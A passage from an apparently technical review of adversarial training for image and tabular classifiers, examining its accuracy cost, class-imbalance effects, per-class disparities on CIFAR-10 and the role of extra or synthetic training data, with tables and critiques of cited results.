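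The low shares of images above the threshold in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST could be due to the datasets' black borders. Many MNIST pixels near the edge are black in every image of a class, and whitening cannot give a constant pixel a variance of 1. If the calculation counts those pixels in d, the threshold is too high and fewer images exceed it.

The ImageNet figure of 0.00 has another likely cause. A class with 10,000 training images has fewer images than the 12,288 dimensions of the space. After centring, n linearly independent images span only n − 1 directions, and whitening gives all of them the same length:

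$$\|z_i\|_2^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\approx n$$

This is because whitening turns the n points into the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, and these corners are all equally far from the centre. With n = 10,000, that distance is about 100, which is below the threshold of √12,288, or about 111. No image can exceed the threshold, whether the tails are light or heavy.

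Hu and colleagues do not specify how many images they used in the calculation. Adding the 2,000 validation images would raise the common length to about 110, still below the threshold. If they used all 13,000 images in a category, the argument would no longer apply, but an exact zero would then be hard to explain because the average squared length would almost equal d.

The outlier shares are therefore not evidence that CIFAR-10 has heavy tails, though none of this proves that its tails are light. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so no image dataset can have the unbounded tails that the Cauchy theorem relies on. It would be better to test the tails of the scores a classifier gives to each class, because the error rates depend on those tails.

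### The weak classifier as an explanation

A simpler account of CIFAR-10 starts from the low accuracy of the two-layer network. In a Gaussian mixture where the ordinary rule gets 72.5% right with balanced classes, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.6. Imbalance alone then brings minority accuracy down quickly:

| Ordinary training | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formula, minority accuracy | 72.5% | 51% | 23% | 9% |
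| CIFAR-10, measured minority accuracy | 74% | 33% | 5% | 0% |

At R = 10 the formula allows only about 10 points of extra disparity, so heavy tails aren't needed to explain the rise and fall. The measured accuracies fall faster than the formula predicts, much as they did in the Holtsmark run. Heavy tails could explain this, but so could the shortage of dog images, with only 444 for training at R = 10.

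Hu and colleagues considered two versions of this explanation and rejected both. To test whether scarce data was the cause, they cut MNIST to 53 images of the majority class and 5 of the minority. Minority accuracy fell from 97% to 88%, which they regard as too small a change to explain the results on CIFAR-10. But 1s and 7s are so easy to tell apart that a handful of examples is nearly enough, so we can't infer from this result how many photographs a network needs to learn to tell cats from dogs.

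To test whether the model was too simple, they trained VGG-11, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at R = 10. Its minority accuracy was 23%, compared with 0% for the two-layer network. They conclude that a larger model does not significantly affect the gap in disparity. This does not follow, because they report VGG-11's accuracy only after ordinary training. Since VGG-11 still recognises 23% of the minority, adversarial training could add more than 20 points of disparity, whereas it could add none with the two-layer network.

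The 23% also shows that a network need not ignore the dogs just because cats outnumber them. A better-suited network may recognise more of them. Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 recognised 65% of cats in a harder task with ten balanced classes, at about the largest ℓ∞ radius used here.

Hu and colleagues changed both the model and the dataset between their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments, so comparing the results cannot show which change mattered. Training ResNet-18 on cats and dogs at the same four ratios, with and without attacks, would help settle this. Experiments on imbalanced data with many classes are also relevant, but they usually start from stronger networks.

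### A linear model and a network on the same data

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of model types. Rivas and Frank trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Both models used the Adult Income dataset, which contains census records of 45,222 people. The attacker may change six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours, but not categories such as occupation.

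Rivas and Frank measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on high earners and low earners. On unaltered data, adversarial training reduced it by 2.4 points for the linear model, from 76.5% to 74.0%, and by 0.7 points for the network, from 78.3% to 77.5%. Under an attack with a radius of 0.3 standard deviations, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 64% to 72% for the linear model and from 63% to 74% for the network. The network, which is the more flexible model, gained more robustness and lost less accuracy on unaltered data, as one would expect if part of the linear model's loss came from its being linear.

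They mainly examine differences between men and women, whereas the linear theorems concern differences in accuracy between classes. Sex is neither the label here nor an input to the models. The true-positive rate, which is the share of high earners that a model correctly identifies, was higher for men than for women. Adversarial training widened this gap from 12.2 to 17.3 points in the linear model, but only from 8.0 to 8.7 points in the network.

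The theorems concern the accuracy on each income class, which can also be calculated from the published rates. High earners make up about 31% of the men and 11% of the women, so the imbalance ratio of low to high earners is roughly 2 for men and 8 for women.

| Model and group | High earners, ordinary | High earners, adversarial | Low earners, ordinary | Low earners, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
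| Linear, men | 61.6% | 57.6% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Linear, women | 49.4% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Network, men | 65.2% | 63.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| Network, women | 57.2% | 54.7% | 97.3% | 97.5% |

Nearly all the lost accuracy falls on high earners. Accuracy on low earners changes by less than half a point, and in the network it rises slightly for both sexes. The Gaussian theorem predicts this pattern for classes of unequal size, where the boundary moves towards the minority. The pattern appears in both models but is weaker in the network. The wider gap between the sexes may be a by-product, because both models already identify high-earning women least often, and accuracy for this group falls most when the boundary moves.

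These differences come from only three repetitions, each with a new split of the data. The gap in true-positive rates has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across repetitions, so the network's increase of less than 1 point could easily be noise. The comparison between the models also depends on whether the test inputs are attacked. When they were attacked at a radius of 0.3, adversarial training widened the gap between the sexes in all three repetitions for both models, by an average of 2.1 points in the linear model and 3.5 points in the network.

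The training attack was also weak. Rivas and Frank set a radius of 0.3, but their search started at the unaltered input and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change an entry by at most 0.10. Training against the full radius could lower both models' accuracy further and make the linear model's disadvantage larger or smaller.

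## The accuracy cost measured in deep networks, and what more data does to it

Adversarial training still lowers the standard accuracy of deep networks on photographs, even when every class has the same number of images. On CIFAR-10, published robust networks are on average about 8 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Much of this gap comes from a shortage of training data, because it shrinks to 2 or 3 points with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The linear theorems on average accuracy assume unlimited data, so they can explain at most the gap that remains.

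### Robust networks beside ordinary ones

Papers on robust networks usually give standard and robust accuracy but leave out the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for the 186 adversarially trained networks listed in RobustBench, taking the ordinary networks' accuracies from the original papers and public model collections. For 90 of the robust networks, the comparison uses an ordinary network with the same architecture, which Bunzel calls a direct match. For another 94, it uses a related architecture as a proxy.

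The accuracy costs below, in percentage points, come from direct matches only.

| Dataset and attack | Robust networks | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Direct matches | Mean accuracy cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 41 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 9 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 10 | 14.0 | 6.9 to 21.5 |
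| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 30 | 8.5 | −0.4 to 20.5 |

A figure caption in the paper gives a narrower range of 4.8 to 7.8 points for the direct matches on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. That range cannot be right, because the average in the paper's table is 7.9 points.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has only 500. Its larger drop in accuracy could come from having fewer images per class or from having classes that look more alike, and Bunzel's comparison cannot separate the two.

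The proxy matches on CIFAR-100 seem to contain an error. The most robust network on that dataset has a standard accuracy of 75.1%, which Bunzel puts 20.2 points below its reference. The reference accuracy would then be 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for the proxy architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, from the same family of image networks, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real gap is probably nearer 6 points.

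Two features of the method make the cost look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust networks in the main CIFAR-10 group were trained with extra data, while the ordinary networks were not. On ImageNet, Bunzel took the reference accuracies from networks trained with an older recipe, although an improved one exists.

### The smaller cost under ℓ2 attacks

In the ℓ2 group, every robust network with a direct match loses at least 0.8 points of standard accuracy. Two others score higher than their references, but those references are only proxies. The most robust network, a WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers and 16 times the basic width), has a standard accuracy of 95.5%, which is 0.2 points above its reference, a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The other network is 0.4 points above its reference.

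ℓ2 training may lower accuracy only slightly because the attack is weaker, with a radius of 0.5 that is less than a third of the Euclidean length an ℓ∞ attacker can reach at 8/255. This is a simpler explanation than the linear result that ℓ2 training doesn't lower accuracy when two equal-sized classes are spherical.

A fairer comparison would use an ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255, which allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.43. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet at that radius, and its standard accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. This drop of 1.9 points is smaller than the ℓ2 average of 4.0. The networks and training methods differ, but these figures give no reason to think that ℓ2 robustness inherently reduces accuracy less than ℓ∞ robustness does.

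The ℓ2 cost is also too large for the spherical model to explain. It could come from data that vary more in some directions than in others, as in Kumano's theorem, or from too little training data.

### The most robust networks

Bunzel lists these networks as the most robust in each group:

| Dataset and attack | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
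| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse, a step applied after adversarial training that replaces a feature's value with its average when the two are close. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. The last column includes the effects of differences in architecture and training data as well as the accuracy lost to robustness, so it overstates the loss from adversarial training alone.

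These results date from 2024, and RobustBench contained no newer network when Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026. Progress before then was uneven. Among newly published CIFAR-10 networks robust to ℓ∞ attacks, mean standard accuracy rose from 87.5% in 2022 to 93.2% in 2023, then fell to 91.4% in 2024.

### How correct examples can increase error

Adversarial training could lower accuracy even with unlimited data, as it does in the linear models, or the drop could come from having too few training examples. Raghunathan and colleagues show how too few examples can cause it in a linear regression where the true rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The theory covered so far excludes this case, because no classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues is both accurate and robust, and no linear classifier is both in Nakkiran's rounding task.

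Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three input coordinates, with true weights (1, 0, 1) and no noise. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is (0, 0, 1). If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output, 1, the shortest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1).

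The expected squared error on new inputs is

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1)^2+\lambda_2(\hat\theta_2-\theta_2)^2+\lambda_3(\hat\theta_3-\theta_3)^2$$

where θ is the true weight, θ̂ the learned one, and λ measures how much new inputs vary along that coordinate. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, the error was 1 before the extra example and is 2.75 after it. The extra example improved the first weight but spoiled the second, which had been correct by luck, and inputs vary much more along the second coordinate. A third example, such as (1, −1, 0) with output 1, determines all the weights and brings the error to zero.

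In this setting, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra correct examples can raise the error only if inputs vary more in some directions than in others and all the examples together are too few to determine every weight.

Adversarial training also adds correct examples, namely altered inputs with their original labels. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted to points on a staircase. With only a few points, the curve is almost a straight line and follows the overall slope well. If it must also be flat near each point, as the staircase is, it bends to fit those steps and becomes very inaccurate further away. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, had already constructed a learning problem in which adversarial training needs more examples than ordinary training to reach high accuracy on unaltered inputs, although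 the best predictor is both accurate and robust.

### Fewer labelled images, more unlabelled ones

If this explanation is right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy less as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, from one fortieth of the images to all of them, and the drop in accuracy did shrink with more data. The networks fitted almost every training image, attacked or not, so a lack of capacity does not explain the drop. However, the networks were small and could fit attacked images only at small radii such as 2/255, so the trend might differ at the usual 8/255.

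They also tested the effect of extra images directly, using robust self-training. An ordinary network first guesses labels for a large set of unlabelled images. A second network then trains adversarially on the labelled and unlabelled images together.

In the regression example, this method removes the harm. Unlabelled inputs show how much the data vary along each coordinate. Of the weights that fit both examples, the method chooses those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary learner's. These weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and they reduce the error to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary learner, and its robust error equals its standard error.

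On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large web collection, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
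| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images helped adversarial training more than ordinary training. They raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points with PGD, compared with 1.2 points for ordinary training. A fair comparison gives both kinds of training the same images. On that basis, adding the extra images shrinks the gap in standard accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6 with PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 with TRADES, or by about two fifths in each case. The PGD figures without extra images are identical to those that Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, so that baseline may not have exactly the same architecture as the others.

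The images left an accuracy cost of 4.6 points, whereas unlabelled data removes the cost entirely in the regression theorem. But the theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and no noise, so this result does not settle whether more data would remove the remaining cost.

Robust accuracy also rose, by 12.7 points with PGD. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues explain such a gain with a Gaussian model in which learning a robust classifier takes many more labelled examples than learning an ordinary one. They prove that unlabelled examples can make up the difference.

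### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training on very few examples can lower even the robust accuracy it is meant to raise. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier on data where the first of d input coordinates is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The sign of that coordinate therefore always gives the label, and the remaining coordinates are noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, and by less than r/2, so it can never reverse the sign.

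With unlimited data, the best ordinary and robust rules both use only the first coordinate, and neither makes mistakes. But when there are fewer training examples than noise coordinates, the noise alone can separate the examples. The classifier in the theorem maximises the distance between its boundary and the nearest training example, so it also uses the noise, in proportion to the separation γ that the noise provides. If d is much larger than the number of examples n, γ is about σ√(d/n).

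An attack with radius ε during training reduces the separation along the first coordinate from r/2 to r/2 − ε but leaves γ unchanged. The classifier then relies less on the signal and more on the noise. Under a test attack of radius ε′, its error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon)(r/2-\varepsilon')}{\gamma\,\sigma}\right)$$

which rises steadily with ε. In one of their simulations, d is 1,000, n is 50, r is 12, σ is 1 and the test radius is 4. By the formula, the robust error is about 0.3% after ordinary training and about 18% after adversarial training with the same radius. Adversarial training also raises the standard error, from practically zero to about 0.3%.

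Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect with a linear model on real photographs. They trained logistic regression on 300 infrared images to tell two hand gestures apart, and robust accuracy fell as the training radius grew.

Adversarial training can also increase robust error in deep networks when training data is scarce. In one experiment, networks already trained on ImageNet learned to tell water birds from land birds in pictures made by pasting birds onto random backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird but not the background. With 20 training pictures, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, even though training stopped at the best point on held-out pictures in both cases. The attack changed slightly fewer of the adversarially trained network's predictions, but that network made many more mistakes on unaltered pictures.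 With larger training sets, adversarial training improved robust accuracy.

With motion blur applied to the bird, adversarial training similarly did harm with 20 pictures and helped with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training was also counterproductive against an attacker who could black out a 2-by-2-pixel square. With 500 training images, searching harder for the worst square during training raised the robust error further.

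All these attacks are visible and remove information about the object itself, like the attack on the signal coordinate in the theorem. With ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the bird pictures, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy but still raised robust accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of only 2/255, the network trained without attacks got every picture wrong, so adversarial training could not have lowered robust accuracy any further. So for the attacks used in standard benchmarks, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy more when data are scarce, but it still improves robustness.

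### Hundreds of millions of synthetic images

Since 2020, image generators have provided far more training data than Tiny Images did. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. They used TRADES with ten PGD steps per image, which takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. The network reached a standard accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

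| Network | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-82-8 | real and synthetic | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic-only network | synthetic only | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | real and synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Ordinary WideResNets reach 95% to 96% on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training now lowers accuracy by about 2 points. As with Tiny Images, a fair comparison would give the ordinary network the same extra images, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not report such a run. The gap is 2.7 points when measured against the 96.4% that Raghunathan and colleagues obtained with ordinary self-training. The new networks are also larger than those of 2020, so some of the improvement may come from size.

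In the synthetic-only result, the generators had learned from CIFAR-10's training images, so the network did not need newly collected photographs to become more accurate. Those 50,000 images seem to contain enough information for a much better robust classifier than adversarial training produces from them directly.

The quality of synthetic images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven sets of synthetic images using FID, a score that is zero when the statistics of synthetic and real images are identical. Networks trained on better images reached a lower loss with the same computation and benefited more from additional images.

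More data improves robustness much less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as masks and altered colours. The attack success rate was only about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. Even this difference may overstate the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

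### Whether unlimited data would remove the cost

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their training runs to predict the loss of larger ones. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, so E is the loss that no amount of data or computation would remove. Two ways of fitting the formula put E at 0.48 and 0.52, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

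This loss combines mistakes on unaltered images with the effects of attacks, so it does not show how much standard accuracy would still be missing. The estimate that reaching human performance under attack would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations is also a long extrapolation, since the largest runs used a little over 10²¹.

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team classified 64% of them correctly on average. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

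Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative sample, but the finding casts doubt on Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption that an attack never changes the correct answer, which the data-shortage explanation relies on. At a radius of 8/255, attacks on a highly robust network seem to change the correct answer for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' measurement of a wide separation between classes, because an altered cat photo can look like a dog without being close to any dog photo in the dataset.

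Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create such images. The network must then learn to give the old label to a picture that now looks like something else. More data would not remove this conflict, which resembles the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The conflict could account for some of the remaining 2 or 3 points, but nobody has measured how much. One could test this by leaving these images out of the attacks during training and checking whether standard accuracy recovers.

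### Changing the training method

Other researchers have tried to reduce the cost without extra data. The 2026 paper *Robust Alignment* starts with an experiment on training images close to the decision boundary, meaning those that an attack with a tenth of the usual radius can push across it. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed the network's robust accuracy, and a suitable strength improved its standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust.

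The method weakens the attack on images near the boundary and adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, it attacks two altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and blends the results. The term penalizes the network when its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two versions before the attack. The table compares this method with ordinary PGD adversarial training. The results are averages over three runs, and the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

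| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy, PGD | Standard accuracy, new method | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

Robust accuracy improves in every row, but standard accuracy improves only for the smaller network. Bunzel reports 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the drop in standard accuracy shrinks from about 10.1 points to 9.3. For the larger network, the drop stays at about 8.5 points.

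A stronger version of the method, built on an existing training system, reaches 82.8% standard and 51.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 2021 method in the same comparison reached 84.1% and 49.8%. Five years of refinements on the same data have added nearly 2 points of robust accuracy without improving standard accuracy, at least for networks of this size. Training on additional images has had a much larger effect.

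Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can also avoid some of the accuracy loss. MixedNUTS, which does this, has the highest standard accuracy, 95.2%, on Bunzel's list for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Because the ordinary classifier was not adversarially trained, this figure is not evidence that adversarial training itself now reduces accuracy less.

### When standard accuracy rises

Adversarial training can improve standard accuracy when the attack resembles variation already found between photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about a tenth of their width. During training, they tried ten random combinations per image and used the one the network handled worst. Standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% when they added unlabelled images. Choosing the rotation and shift at random gave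 95.1%, so the gain came from training on more varied images rather than from searching for the worst combination.

With small ℓ∞ attacks, they obtained gains only by adding unlabelled images:

| ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| 2/255 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 95.2% |

The ordinary network in this table was trained without unlabelled images. In the earlier comparison at 8/255, adding them raised a larger ordinary network's accuracy by 1.2 points, more than either gain in this table, so the extra images may explain the whole improvement.

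Raghunathan and colleagues also mention AdvProp, a method that has raised standard accuracy on ImageNet by training on ordinary and attacked images together. It normalises the two kinds separately inside the network, so that the statistics of attacked images do not distort how the network processes ordinary ones.

Adversarial training can also raise standard accuracy when the training set is very small, which seems to contradict the finding that it lowers accuracy most when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw such gains when they trained against ℓ2 attacks on few images, especially on MNIST, and accuracy fell below that of standard training only as they added more. A theoretical result that Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to Min and colleagues (2020) may reconcile the two findings. For weak attacks, the drop in accuracy first grows with the number of training examples, then shrinks,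 and disappears with unlimited data. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, the drop remains however much data there is. The MNIST experiments may have covered the range where the drop grows and the CIFAR-10 experiments the range where it shrinks, but nobody has measured the full pattern on one set of photographs.

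## Class-by-class results for deep networks trained on balanced data

When every class has the same number of training images, class size cannot explain why adversarial training harms some classes more than others. In audits of deep networks trained on such data, adversarial training consistently widens the accuracy gap between classes, and hard classes usually lose the most accuracy. Easy classes also lose accuracy, which cannot happen in the simplest linear model. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the widening would be expected even if adversarial training made every class harder to the same degree.

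### Error rates on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 normally and another against PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They measured standard and robust error for each class, using 20-step PGD as the test attack. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Increase | Robust error, adversarial training |
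|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 23.5 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 16.9 | 66.4 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 16.9 | 68.4 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 14.7 | 74.7 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 47.0 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 51.5 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 42.3 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 44.9 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 34.3 |

With adversarial training, the average standard error rose from 5.8% to 16.2%, and the accuracy gap between the best class (cars) and the worst (cats) grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. After ordinary training, the robust error was 100% in every class, so there was no robustness gap between classes.

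These figures are somewhat uncertain. The paper gives the adversarially trained network's standard error on cats as 32.8%, 33.8% and 34.8% in different places. Each class has 1,000 test images, so an error of 1.8% on cars is only 18 misclassified images.

The larger WideResNet-28 showed a similar pattern. Standard error rose from 10.0% to 24.6% for cats, from 9.0% to 26.2% for dogs, from 1.9% to 4.9% for cars and from 3.3% to 6.3% for ships. Dogs and birds lost slightly more accuracy than cats, although cats were the hardest class after ordinary training.

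On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the hardest digit was 8, and adversarial training raised its standard error the most, from 6.1% to 19.8%. But the digits 0 and 6 both started at 3.6% and ended at 8.8% and 13.3% respectively, so a class's initial standard error does not fully determine how much that error rises. SVHN is also imbalanced, with many more 1s than 9s. Xu and colleagues report similar disparities on CIFAR-10 after training against ℓ2 attacks, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label.

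### Comparison with the linear prediction

All ten classes lost accuracy in both CIFAR-10 networks, as did all ten digits on SVHN. The theorem of Xu and colleagues for classes of unequal spread correctly predicts the loss for the hard classes, but it also predicts that the easy classes gain accuracy. The extended model with weak features allows the easy classes to lose accuracy too.

The accuracy losses in Xu and colleagues' experiments range from 2.9 to 23.5 points, whereas the theorem predicts equal losses for classes of equal size and equal covariance. The classes must therefore differ in something other than their number of images. Xu and colleagues did not measure how widely each class spreads, so their experiments do not establish that spread causes the unequal losses.

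Another possible cause is that some classes closely resemble others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) favour this explanation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They compared the pattern of standard accuracy across classes in many ordinary networks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape. On CIFAR-10, every pair of architectures had a similarity above 0.93, and changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule hardly altered the pattern. On ImageNet, an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had similar patterns, but the gaps between classes were larger in the adversarially trained network. These similarities suggest that much of the pattern comes from the images.

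An ordinary ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 was least accurate on cats and dogs. When it confused two classes, it usually mistook each for the other at similar rates. In Xu and colleagues' networks, adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on both cats and dogs. The main effect must be that the network separates the two less well, because merely moving the boundary between them should have raised accuracy on one at the other's expense.

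### Points, ratios and log-odds

Whether adversarial training harms cats more than cars depends on how the harm is measured. The error rate on unperturbed images rises by more than five times as many percentage points for cats as for cars, but it is multiplied by similar factors, 3.1 for cats and 3.4 for cars. Xu and colleagues describe the disparity after ordinary training as negligible, but the network already made 6.3 times as many errors on cats as on cars, compared with 5.7 times as many after adversarial training.

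Ratios of accuracy give a different answer from ratios of error. Accuracy falls by 26% of its former value for cats (from 88.7% to 65.2%) and by only 4% for cars (from 98.2% to 93.9%). Log-odds remove this conflict. The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. If a class's error goes from e₀ to e₁, the shift is

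$$\ln\frac{e_1}{1-e_1}-\ln\frac{e_0}{1-e_0}$$

The log-odds of error rise by 1.43 for cats, from odds of 113:887 to 348:652, and by 1.27 for cars. Using accuracy instead of error changes only the sign of these shifts.

The scale matters because a small loss of discriminating power pushes more images across the decision boundary in a class with many images near it than in a class with few. Error rates can therefore rise by different numbers of percentage points even when the added difficulty is the same for every class.

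One can test this by assuming that adversarial training shifts every class's log-odds of error by the same amount. A shift of 1.18 reproduces the ResNet-18's average standard error of 16.2%, and the last column gives the error each class would then have.

| Class | Ratio of errors | Log-odds shift | Measured error after adversarial training (%) | Error with an equal shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
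| Cat | 3.1 | 1.43 | 34.8 | 29.2 |
| Dog | 2.7 | 1.20 | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| Bird | 3.6 | 1.49 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| Deer | 3.4 | 1.40 | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Horse | 1.9 | 0.68 | 9.8 | 15.1 |
| Frog | 2.5 | 0.99 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Truck | 2.2 | 0.85 | 9.5 | 12.7 |
| Plane | 2.9 | 1.16 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Ship | 1.8 | 0.63 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Car | 3.4 | 1.27 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

The gap between cats and cars was 9.5 points after ordinary training and 28.7 after adversarial training. Equal shifts for both classes would have widened it to 23.6 points, so they account for almost three quarters of the increase.

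The result depends somewhat on the choice of log-odds. In the Gaussian models, the natural scale is the signal-to-noise ratio z, which gives an error rate of Φ(−z). Lowering z by 0.61 in every class also reproduces the average error, but it gives a disparity of 20.5 points and accounts for a little under three fifths of the increase. On this scale, performance does fall more for cats (0.82) than for cars (0.55).

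Adversarial training harms some classes more than others on either scale. The log-odds shift is 0.8 larger for cats than for ships, about three times the sampling error of that difference, while the difference between cats and cars is well within sampling error. Horses and deer had similar errors after ordinary training (5.2% and 6.1%), but after adversarial training the error for deer was more than twice that for horses.

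The claim that adversarial training harms hard classes most is well supported when harm is measured in percentage points, but much less so when it is measured in log-odds. Across the ten classes, the correlation between error under ordinary training and the increase in error under adversarial training is 0.89 in percentage points and 0.44 in log-odds.

Percentage points are usually the right measure for someone who relies on the classifier, because 23.5 more mistakes in every 100 cat pictures matter to that person whatever their cause. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether adversarial training affects classes differently.

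### Networks with similar average accuracy

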